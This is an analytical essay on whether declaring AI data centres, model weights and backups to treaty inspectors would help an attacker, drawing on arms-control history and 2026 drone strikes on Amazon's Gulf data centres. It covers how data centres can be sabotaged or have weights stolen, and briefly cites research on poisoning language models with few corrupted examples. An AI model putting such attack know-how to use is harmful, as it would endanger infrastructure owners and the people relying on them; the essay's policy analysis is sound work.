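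The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked alike from the outside and had identical first stages. American inspectors needed to know which missile was leaving the factory, but the Soviets did not want them to examine the SS-25. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, helped develop a solution in which inspectors at the factory gate would use an X-ray device called CargoScan. It could measure a missile's second stage through the closed canister, and the two missiles' second stages had different dimensions. The inspectors would therefore learn whether the missile was banned and very little else about it.

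The treaty allowed each side to monitor the gates of one of the other's factories and to inspect certain other sites at short notice. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would catch enough of them.

Soviet leaders were changing their minds about inspections at about the same time. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had basically been an attempt to hide weaknesses. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the factories, although the Americans had asked only to post them at the gates.

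Coe and Vaynman do not report that either side used the inspections to prepare an attack. The Soviets did complain that CargoScan was collecting images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed, which shows how closely they watched the device. Memoirs, declassified American papers and accounts of Politburo meetings support this history, so the evidence of what each side feared is fairly strong.

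It is harder to say how much the sensor contributed to the success. Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986, the year the Politburo overruled Akhromeev, and relations between the superpowers were improving. A government that no longer expects a war has less to fear from inspectors, whatever equipment they bring. The INF Treaty shows that a narrower inspection can replace one that neither side would accept, but it is weaker evidence that a government expecting an attack would accept even the narrower one.

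### Iran's nuclear programme

In April 2015, when negotiators had just announced the outline of a nuclear agreement with Iran, the political scientist Austin Long argued that Americans who wanted to bomb Iran should support it. In Good Authority's *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (2015), he gave three military reasons:

- Inspectors would continuously monitor the factories and suppliers that made Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American intelligence could use what they learned to build lists of targets. Bombing these sites as well as the enrichment plants might prevent Iran from rebuilding for a decade or more.
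- Iran would have to gather most of its centrifuges at Natanz, which was much easier to bomb than the deeply buried plant at Fordo.
- More inspections would reveal patterns in what Iran tried to hide, so intelligence agencies would know where to concentrate their own spying.

Long added that the agreement would make an attack less politically damaging. If Iran broke its promises, other countries would be more likely to see a strike as a response to cheating and to keep their sanctions in place. He suggested that Congress should demand more spending on intelligence and target development as a condition of accepting the deal. His second reason, that centrifuges would be gathered in one vulnerable place, does not depend on what inspectors learn, because it helps an attacker who already knows where the place is. Gathering AI chips in declared facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, would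 help an attacker in the same way.

Long had spent years studying military options against Iran, so the forecast shows how an attacker might think, but it isn't evidence of what happened later. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then stopped allowing monitoring of its centrifuge workshops. By 2025, much of the supply-chain information that Long expected inspectors to collect would have been years old.

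Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are using nuclear material for peaceful purposes, had been in the country until the war. According to the IAEA, they had verified Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, a few days before Israel attacked.

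Iranian officials have since made several distinct accusations against the IAEA. One is that its reports gave Israel an excuse to attack, which concerns the motive for the attack and not the choice of targets. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that his warnings about Iran's programme could never justify a war, as Stickings (2025) reported during the fighting.

A more serious accusation is that the agency gave Israel information that helped it carry out the strikes. Grossi called this "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post (2025), and said the sites and much of what went on inside them were already public knowledge. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated the charge in November 2026. Anadolu Agency's *İran* quotes him as saying that Grossi had become an agent of Iran's enemies and was passing them information.

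Iran's delegation to the IAEA also told the agency's board that past breaches of confidentiality had exposed sensitive information, and that saboteurs had later used it against inspected sites. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported the claim in *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تتحمل مسؤولية تجاه الهجمات على المنشآت النووية*, but did not say which breaches or acts of sabotage the delegation meant.

None of these reports contains evidence that an attacker used inspection data to aim a bomb. Grossi's reply makes it unlikely that Israel and the United States needed inspectors to find the main sites. It does not settle whether inspections helped them, because an attacker that knows where a building is may still want to know what is in each room.

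On 18 November 2026 Grossi said that Iran had not given the agency information about its declared nuclear material and facilities, or access to them, since the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The exception is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and which inspectors visited in September 2026. The agency therefore cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

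Iran has also withheld the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it told the IAEA about in June 2025. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. When Grossi mentioned in March 2026 that the plant was underground at Isfahan, Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments "deeply troubling" and warned against unauthorised disclosure, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*.

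Iran says that it cannot discuss further monitoring while the American president keeps threatening its nuclear sites. It also told the agency that it was worried about confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, Boston 25 News reported. Eslami has demanded an approved protocol for inspections in wartime before anyone visits the damaged sites, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Grossi acknowledged to Rudaw in October 2025 that the attacks had left Iran with concerns that the agency should address.

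### Other reasons to refuse

A government that refuses inspections may be breaking the rules. Iraq broke them in the early 1990s, which made its later refusals look worse. Without access to the uranium, nobody can tell whether Iran is breaking them. But a government may also want to hide things unrelated to cheating, such as Britain's empty stores or Saddam's bodyguards.

Domestic politics can also lead a state to refuse inspections. In the United States, sceptics of arms control often demanded stricter verification than the Soviet Union would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that these demands would not have blocked an agreement if inspections had been harmless, because both sides could then have accepted whatever level satisfied the most suspicious politicians. Their reply is weaker for the Soviet Union, where inspections threatened the generals' standing by exposing their failures and gave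 Gorbachev a better view of what his own armed forces were doing. The generals therefore had reason to resist even if they thought an American attack was very unlikely.

Some governments object to inspections as a matter of sovereignty. The American paper of 1963 listed this as a secondary Soviet concern, since Soviet leaders did not want a rival source of authority operating in their country. Yet they accepted American inspectors on Soviet soil under the INF Treaty, so they evidently valued the agreement more than sovereignty. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Soviet Union cannot have rejected inspections on principle, because it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959. This is weaker evidence, since even a government that cared only about sovereignty could have accepted inspections outside its own territory.

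Governments can also use access as leverage in negotiations. In June 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would consider access to the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement, and only after the other side had actually lifted its sanctions, according to Ekonomim's *İran, vurulan nükleer tesislerin denetleneceğini açıklamasını yalanladı*. The demand for sanctions relief suggests that fear of being bombed is not Iran's only reason for withholding access, though it may be one of them. Gharibabadi has also complained that the attackers bombed inspected sites and then blamed Iran for the lack of access, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*.

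### From disclosure to attack

There is much better evidence that fear of inspections has blocked agreements than that inspections have caused attacks. Iraq is the closest case to an attack caused by inspections, because the CIA reportedly had contacts with coup plotters and bombers hit some of the same units that inspectors monitored. But the United States wanted to overthrow Saddam before it had any inspectors in the country, so the inspections may have helped it try but did not give it the motive.

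Refusing inspections was dangerous too. The 1998 bombing followed directly from Butler's report that Iraq was not cooperating, and Coe and Vaynman think the lack of convincing inspections contributed to the 2003 invasion. It isn't obvious that Saddam chose the smaller risk.

An inspection can also make an attack more likely without revealing any targets, because an accurate count can alarm a rival. When the IAEA counted Iran's uranium, it told Iran's enemies how close Iran was to having enough material for a bomb. Israel said it attacked to stop Iran from getting one, though it had its own intelligence and might have attacked without the IAEA's figures.

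The small number of proven cases does not show that inspections are safe, for two reasons. First, an attacker that used inspection data would have good reason to keep that secret, so the lack of proof means less than it normally would. Second, governments tend to refuse the inspections they fear most. The INF inspections went ahead because both sides had come to think them fairly harmless, and nobody learned what would have happened if Britain had opened its stores in 1932. The inspections of Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s are more informative because neither country could easily refuse them, and Iraq's fears turned out to be at least partly justified.

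Striking inspected countries has deprived attackers of information, because the inspections stopped. After the 1998 strikes on Iraq, UN weapons inspectors did not return until late 2002, and American intelligence had to rely largely on guesswork in the meantime. In Iran, the attackers damaged the sites they knew about, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium. A government that bombed a rival's declared data centres would probably also lose its inspectors, and would have to find any surviving copies of the model weights without them.

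## What an attacker who knew the locations could destroy

An attacker could destroy a rival's data centre without destroying its models, if the weights were backed up elsewhere. Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, reports in *Mistral Large 4* that one of its models has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, these would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By contrast, the largest operating AI data centre draws an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. An attacker with a list of data centres could therefore do much more lasting damage to a rival's compute than to its weights, unless the list also included every backup.

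### Compute

An attacker can find the largest data centres without a treaty. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have built a model of AI rivalry that includes estimates of the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. The estimates put Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 751 megawatts, and OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, at 295.

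Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, and says only that they are in 39 regions around the world, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Iran was still able to hit two of the data centres.

A register would still help an attacker find smaller sites, and it could show which of the visible buildings mattered. Suppose a country has ten similar data centres, three of which hold nearly all its AI chips, and a rival has enough missiles to destroy three buildings. If the rival chooses at random, it will destroy an average of 0.9 important sites. If it knows what each building contains, it can destroy all three. In this case, knowing how many chips each site holds helps the attacker more than knowing the addresses, which it could have found without the register.

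An attacker may not need to destroy any chips. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf give some idea of how such an attack works in practice and how long its effects last.

### The Gulf attacks of 2026

Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

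Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other. Each zone is a separate group of data centres that can take over from another. AWS (2026) first reported on its public status page that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its generators. About 18 hours after the first reports of trouble, AWS said that a second zone had also lost power. Amazon had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. With two zones down, many customers could no longer save or retrieve data.

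AWS later confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the Emirates. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Amazon's data centres have backup power and water supplies, but these were of little use once firefighters had shut off the power to a building and soaked it.

Accounts differ on how Iran damaged the third site, in Bahrain. AWS described a drone strike "in close proximity" to the building, AP wrote that a drone had landed nearby, and Tom's Hardware mentioned a nearby explosion. Help Net Security attributed the damage to debris from a downed drone. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

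These differences affect what a defender can learn from the attack. If debris caused the damage, the site lost service even though someone had brought the drone down, and air defences protect less than they seem to. If the Iranian claim is true, the attackers cared about what the site was used for, and a government that disclosed which of its data centres did military work would help an enemy choose which to attack.

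Amazon kept raising its estimate of the recovery time. On 1 March it expected recovery to take several hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it said repairs in both countries would take several months.

On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had again disrupted its Bahrain region, but it did not immediately say whether a drone had hit the building (Bensinger, 2026, Reuters). *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of damage from another strike at the start of April. AWS says that the loss of a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable.

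In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still trying to recover data from the other two zones. More than 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five in each place, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

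Most customers restarted their work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. But those in Bahrain had about a month between losing the first zone and losing the second, and Amazon urged them to leave during that time. A first strike on every site at once would not give customers that time to copy their data.

In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. If it is true, Iran fired several missiles at a cloud region that had been out of service since April.

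### The threat to Stargate

About a month after the first attacks, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets, and then threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates. Help Net Security reports that Iran did not carry out the threat.

Stargate would have been easy to find without a register. In May 2025, Emirati leaders unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi in front of President Trump. OpenAI agreed to be the first tenant, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper presents the war as a new risk for such projects but does not say that Iran's threat delayed the lease. If an attacker can discourage investors by threatening a well-known site, it may get part of what it wants without firing at it.

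Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply outside the site.

### How long compute takes to replace

Amazon's Gulf sites were ordinary cloud data centres. AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and their chips make them far more expensive. The Wall Street Journal gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so rebuilding a 946-megawatt site from nothing would cost about $47 billion.

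Besides the expense, training clusters are slow to rebuild, according to Brookings, which notes that in some parts of the United States a new data centre can wait years for power and a grid connection. Renting other companies' chips would not be easy either. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, said after the September announcement that few people realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. An owner might still recover faster than Amazon has if the attacker damaged only the power supply and the war ended soon.

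How much an owner loses in one strike depends mostly on how it distributes its chips. Amazon lost most of two regions out of 39 and could keep operating almost everywhere else. A country that kept a gigawatt of computing at one site could lose all of it in one strike, while one that divided it equally among twenty sites would lose 5% with each site. An attacker would also have to find all twenty and might overlook some because they are small, but a register would give it their locations.

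### Weights

Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the model weights inside it. An attacker that knows where a developer runs its model can still guess that a working copy is there, so disclosing the data centre's location would reveal little more. Bombing the building would destroy that copy, but an owner with a backup and a working one-gigabit-per-second connection could send a terabyte of weights to another site in a little over two hours. Rebuilding the data centre might take years.

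The weights become hard to replace only if the owner has no other copy. It would then have to train the model again, which would require enough surviving compute. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the weights of a frontier model as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, data and labour. The same risk applies to an unfinished model. Developers normally save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so a developer that stores them away from the cluster would lose only the work since the last copy if the cluster were struck.

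A rival might prefer to steal the weights rather than destroy them. IAPS notes that a thief could easily use a stolen model, although a file of a terabyte or more is hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed. Theft would not disarm the owner, who would still have a copy, but it could remove the owner's lead.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a government that bombed a rival's data centre could expect to delay the project, but probably not to erase models the rival had already trained.

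### Backups

Keeping locations secret protects an AI rival's backups better than it protects anything else the rival owns. A backup drive needs no cooling towers or power lines that a satellite could see, and it can sit in a safe or an ordinary office. An owner therefore gives up much more protection by disclosing where its backups are than by disclosing where its largest data centres are.

Suppose a government has ten backups, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of destroying all ten. If disclosure raises the chance for each backup to 95%, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The government would then need around 135 disclosed backups to be as safe as it was with ten hidden ones.

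Now suppose the same attacker already has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten large data centres, because it has watched them from orbit for years. Disclosing their addresses would not change that figure.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. When an attacker has to find every copy, a modest increase in its chance of finding each one greatly increases its chance of finding them all. Planners who proposed moving missiles among many shelters relied on a similar effect.

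A government could declare some of its backups and keep the rest secret. If it declared seven and hid three, the chance of losing all ten would be about 9%. Disclosing backups serves neither side well. The owner loses most of its protection, and even if the list is complete, the rival cannot be sure of that. It could visit ten drives and confirm that they held the model, but no inspection could prove that there was no eleventh. A register of AI chips like the one Scher and colleagues propose would not need to include backups, because a drive contains no AI chips.

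### When backups fail together

The calculation for ten hidden backups holds only if they are independent, and real backups often are not. The same person may be able to delete several of them, or one key may unlock them all. The table shows how much this could matter.

| Ten backups, each with a 50% chance of loss if hidden and 95% if disclosed | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|
| All hidden and independent | 0.1% |
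| All hidden, but with a 5% chance that one operator's mistake or betrayal destroys every copy | 5% |
| All hidden, but with a 20% chance that the attacker steals the full list | 12% |
| All hidden, but encrypted with one key that exists in a single place and has a 50% chance of loss | 50% |
| All disclosed and independent | 60% |

In the example with one operator, the risk is about fifty times what it was with independent backups, and making a hundred more copies would barely reduce it. Giving some of the copies to a second operator with no access to the first one's systems would reduce the risk more.

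The stolen list is dangerous because it exposes every backup at once. In that example, each of the ten backups has, on average, a 59% chance of being destroyed. If their fates were independent, all ten would be destroyed only 0.5% of the time, rather than 12%. A government that gave its list to inspectors would have to consider this risk even if it trusted them, because hackers might steal the list from them.

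Losing the encryption key is as bad as losing the copies. An owner can keep spare keys, but each spare gives a thief another chance to read the weights.

Amazon's customers discovered in Bahrain that copies in separate buildings can fail together. A second zone would have protected them against a fire or a power cut, but both zones were within range of the same enemy. AWS acknowledged that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on Amazon's machines, warned in a notice titled *Impaired Cluster Operations* that there was no way to recover data that existed only in the Bahrain region.

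The law can also keep copies too close together. The United Arab Emirates generally requires domestic companies to keep data in the country, but it let some move data abroad after the attacks, according to The Wall Street Journal. A government is likely to be even stricter about the weights of its best models. Keeping every copy at home reduces the risk that a foreign host will steal one, but a war could then threaten them all.

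### Attacks through networks and suppliers

Coordinates are less useful to a saboteur than details of a site's networks, software and equipment. IAPS lists several ways to attack an AI data centre. Attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, or steal model weights through the separate network that operators use to manage the machines. They could also measure the chips' electricity use or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys, though this generally requires a person or device close to the hardware.

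An agreement that kept every location secret but told inspectors who made the cooling controls might protect a site from missiles while exposing it to sabotage. Even the chip serial numbers in Scher and colleagues' register might help a saboteur trace where the owner buys its hardware.

Storing backups far apart does not protect them from a hacker who has the password to all of them. A drive disconnected from every network is safer from hackers, but someone still has to connect it to update the copy.

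A saboteur could also corrupt a model before its owner backs it up. Help Net Security describes research which found that poisoning a language model took a nearly constant number of corrupted training examples, however large the training set was. If the owner did not notice the flaw, it would copy the flaw into every backup. Extra copies would not help, and the owner would need a version from before the sabotage.

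Digital failures also tend to spread further than physical ones, but they are usually quicker to repair. AP contrasts the localised effects of the Gulf strikes with earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world. In November 2026 AWS fixed a fault in Tokyo in less than six hours, while its sites in the Gulf had been having problems for more than eight months. The Tokyo fault was not an attack, however, and recovery would be slower if an intruder were trying to prevent it. A hacker who used the cooling controls to overheat the chips might cause damage that took as long to repair as a bomb's.

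### Weights without compute

Surviving weights are useless without chips to run them, but running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. A standard cabinet holds 32 AI processors, according to Help Net Security. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H100 does, the cabinet has about 2.6 terabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model and its working memory. The site in New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 471,000 processors, or nearly 15,000 such cabinets. A strike could therefore destroy almost all of a country's AI compute and still leave enough to run its best model in a few places.

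Whether a surviving backup gives the owner a second-strike capability depends on what the owner needs the model to do. One server cabinet might be enough to help a general staff plan a response, but it would not be enough to serve millions of users, control thousands of machines at once or train a successor. A rival that wanted to stop the next model could succeed by destroying the large clusters, even if every backup of the current model survived.

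An owner that depends on AI to retaliate needs both the weights and some compute to survive. Suppose ten hidden backups give the weights a 99.9% chance of surviving, but the owner has only a 20% chance of keeping enough chips to use them. If the two are independent, the owner has about a 20% chance of being able to retaliate. An eleventh backup would add almost nothing, so the owner would gain more from scattering some of its chips. Disclosing the ten backups would lower its chance of being able to retaliate to about 8%.

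An owner whose hardware was destroyed might also rent replacements, as Amazon's customers did when they moved to other regions. After the first strike in the Emirates, AWS warned of delays in the zones that were still working because so many customers were moving there. In a larger war, many owners would want the same surviving chips, and their governments might take those chips first.

### Systems that do not own their hardware

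An AI system that runs on somebody else's machines may have no location of its own to disclose. Its operator can run many copies at several sites and move work between them as demand changes, so even an honest list of locations could be out of date an hour later. The system might also be unable to provide such a list, because it may have no access to the operator's records.

The operator knows where the system runs, or can find out, so a rival would have to ask the operator for the locations. The operator might well refuse, since disclosing the locations of its data centres to reassure one system's rival would also expose its other customers. A promise from the system not to move would mean little, because the operator decides where it runs.

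A rival might not need the locations. It could threaten the operator or persuade a government to order a shutdown. Brookings points out that governments can compel companies on their territory to disclose data or change how they operate. If a system has a single operator, one shutdown order could stop every running copy and make every backup inaccessible, however many buildings they were in. The operator would be a shared point of failure, like the one in the table.

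MongoDB was in a similar position in Bahrain, where it ran its customers' databases on machines it did not own. When the cloud region failed, it could not change the databases or move them elsewhere. An AI system that depended on one cloud provider could likewise lose its hardware in a war between states, even if it had no part in the war.

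## Whether a total can be verified without revealing locations

In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 nuclear missiles in the deserts of Nevada and Utah in a way that still let the Soviet Union count them. The missile, called the MX, was a new weapon that carried ten warheads. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos, so the Air Force planned to build 4,600 concrete shelters and shuffle the missiles among them. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how this would have worked and what might have gone wrong.

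### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

The Air Force planned 200 clusters of 23 shelters spaced about a mile apart, with one missile and 22 decoys in each cluster. The Soviet Union would have to aim at all 4,600 shelters unless it knew which 200 held missiles.

OTA assumed that a Soviet warhead had an 85% chance of destroying its target. Suppose the Soviet Union fired 400 warheads. If it knew the locations, it could aim two at each of the 200 missiles and expect to destroy about 195. If it had to guess, it would destroy 340 shelters but only about 15 missiles. Even if it fired one warhead at every shelter, about 30 missiles would survive, carrying a total of 300 warheads.

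This would work only if outsiders could not tell a missile from a decoy. Besides the behaviour of the crews, OTA lists ten kinds of physical evidence that might reveal a missile. The table shows some of them.

| What a spy might detect | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The ground tilting or shaking slightly under the missile's weight | A decoy that weighs the same, about 227 tonnes |
| Heat from equipment drawing 10 to 20 kilowatts | Insulation, and dummy electrical loads in the other shelters |
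| The magnetism of the launcher's metal | Magnetic metal in the decoy, distributed in a similar way |
| Gamma rays and neutrons from the warheads | Shielding |
| Crews doing something different where the real missile is | The same tasks, with the same equipment, in the same time, at every shelter |

To move a missile, the truck would visit every shelter in the cluster. At each one the crew would load or unload the missile, or pretend to. The Air Force could reshuffle all 200 missiles this way in about 9 to 12 hours. Reshuffling would help if Soviet spies had spent months working out where the missiles were, but not if the Soviets had a sensor that could find them again the next day.

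### How the Soviet Union would have counted them

The Air Force planned to assemble the missiles slowly and in the open, where Soviet satellites could see each one. A special vehicle would then take each missile along a single connecting road to its cluster, and large earth barriers would close the cluster off. Satellites could see if anyone removed a barrier to bring in a second missile.

The Soviet Union could also check the shelters themselves. The truck would first take the missile to the cluster's maintenance building, concealing which shelter it came from and leaving a decoy in each of the 23 shelters. Crews would dig away five feet of earth from each roof, lift out two concrete plugs and leave the holes open for two days. The decoys had notches in the top, so the Soviets could see by satellite that no missile was there. Then the crews would close the roofs and the truck would secretly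 return the missile to one of the shelters. The process would take a week.

The Soviet Union would learn that the shelters held no extra missiles, but not where the permitted missile had been or where it would go next. This works because the inspected side empties the shelters before opening them.

The need to make the missiles countable affected the design of the MX basing system from early on. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, report that vertical shelters were the cheapest option. The government was also considering horizontal shelters because critics doubted that anyone could monitor the number of missiles in a vertical system.

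### What could have gone wrong

The Air Force intended to fence only about 2.5 acres around each shelter and leave the rest open to the public, so a spy could get quite close. OTA was particularly worried about the truck, because a single sensor buried in the road halfway along a cluster might reveal which half the missile was in. Ordinary prospectors were also a problem, since they used instruments to search for the same magnetic and chemical traces that might distinguish a missile from a decoy.

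The designers would have had to find and hide every such trace, because a spy could have used any one they missed to locate the missiles. The Americans might also never have known that the locations had been discovered. OTA found no physical reason why the concealment must fail, but said that nobody could judge whether it would work without testing full-scale equipment.

Those tests were due in 1982 and 1983, but President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, arguing that the Soviet Union could build more missiles faster than the United States could build more shelters. OTA's figures partly support this. It thought the Soviet Union might have 7,000 warheads to aim at the MX by 1990, enough to destroy all but about 17 of the 200 missiles. To be sure of saving 100, the Air Force would need 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters, and the cost, including ten years of operation, would rise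 from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion. Soule and Davison's estimates for a similar system ranged from $27 billion to $63 billion, depending almost entirely on how many warheads the Soviet Union chose to build.

The plan would also have brought as many as 250,000 people into thinly populated country and might have ruined thousands of square miles of grazing land. Many people in Nevada and Utah opposed it. So although the MX is the best-known design for letting a rival count weapons without finding them, nobody ever learned whether it would have kept their locations secret.

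Hiding the missiles' locations didn't remove the need for an agreement, because the shelters protected the missiles only if the Soviet Union limited its warheads. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of OTA's report, notes that this dependence would have given Soviet negotiators a strong bargaining position. The Soviet government also argued that every shelter was a missile launcher, and the unratified SALT II treaty would have banned new fixed launchers. The Americans replied that a shelter couldn't launch anything without the equipment that travelled with the missile.

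The chapter's most useful warning for AI is that if the Soviet Union copied the idea, it could very quickly deploy any extra missiles it had secretly stockpiled. It would have 22 spare shelters for every missile, and could put the extra missiles in them openly or otherwise. Soule and Davison point out that earlier agreements had not limited missile production or stockpiles because these were hard to monitor. They calculated that building enough extra shelters to guard against 4,500 unexpected Soviet warheads could cost another $14 billion.

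### START's mobile missiles

By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, the Soviet Union had missiles on trucks and trains. The negotiators again had to let each side count the other's weapons, even though mobile missiles were safest when their locations were secret.

Under the United States Department of State's *Notification Protocol*, each side had to notify the other of the coordinates of every missile silo. For missiles on trucks, it gave the coordinates of the deployment area, which could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. It also gave data from a unique identifier on each mobile missile, so a missile whose identifier was not on the list was a violation wherever inspectors found it.

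The negotiators also covered the stockpiles that earlier agreements had left out. The treaty text in the United States Department of State's *START Treaty* counted a missile from when it first left the factory. Each side could keep at most 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers, and only at certain kinds of site. A base's maintenance building could hold at most two of each type.

In peacetime, the trucks were kept in garages inside restricted areas of up to five square kilometres. The treaty limited the garages' capacity to the number of trucks a government had declared for that area, which made it much harder to add extra missiles secretly. The MX plan, by contrast, had 22 spare shelters for every missile.

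Each side could ask the other to display some of its trucks in the open, with the garage roofs open, so that satellites could count them. Afterwards the trucks could go back under cover or leave on routine movements. In a crisis, a government could disperse them, and their old positions would then be of little use to an attacker.

This arrangement protected a truck only after it had left its garage, so a surprise attack on the garages could have hit many of the missiles. The Soviet Union accepted this risk in return for a treaty, and its other forces, including submarines, could still have retaliated.

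The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes the information needed to check a treaty from the much wider range of things a government would like to know about its rival. A count and a list of identifiers are enough to check a limit on mobile missiles, so inspectors don't need to know a particular missile truck's planned route, which would help only someone who wanted to follow or destroy it.

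### Sealed declarations

Both superpowers were willing to give each other lists of their bases, but a weaker state may not be. The United States has asked North Korea for a complete declaration of its nuclear sites, and North Korea has reason to see this as a request for a target list, which the Americans would keep even if talks collapsed the next month.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea write the full declaration at the start but reveal it one site at a time. At first it would hand over only a cryptographic commitment, a short code that hides the declaration and prevents anyone from changing it later.

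The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short string. The same record always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find a second record that produces it. North Korea publishes the string and keeps the record secret. When it later reveals the record, the Americans run the same calculation and check that the strings match.

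If a record contained only "storage site, ten warheads", the Americans could guess it by trying thousands of likely descriptions until one matched the hash. North Korea therefore adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. The Americans supply a random number as well, which proves that the record isn't an old one.

Philippe and colleagues arrange the records in a tree so that North Korea can open one site at a time. With four sites, North Korea hashes each record, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into one top string, which it publishes. To open site 4, it reveals that record, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. The Americans can recompute the top string from these, so they know that site 4 was in the original declaration but learn nothing about the other three.

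Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across, and expect only about 100 to 200 of them to hold sites. Every square has a place in the tree, including the empty ones. The finished commitment would still fit on a piece of paper.

The empty squares make it risky to leave a site out of the declaration. Suppose American intelligence sees suspicious activity somewhere. The United States gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens that square. If the site is in the declaration, the two sides can inspect it later. If the square is marked "nothing here", inspectors go at once. North Korea can't add the site afterwards and claim that it was on the list all along.

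With enough of these challenges, the Americans could reconstruct the map, because each answer reveals whether one square contains a site. An agreement would probably have to limit the number of challenges or require some evidence before each one.

A sealed declaration can also be false. The seal shows only that nobody has changed it, so inspectors still have to check that each opened record matches what is on the ground. Philippe and colleagues want North Korea to promise not to move weapons between sites during the inspections. Otherwise it could move the same warheads ahead of the inspectors, or hide a surplus at sites they had already visited. But under this kind of freeze, warheads at an opened site cannot be hidden again, whereas an MX missile could be hidden again after a count.

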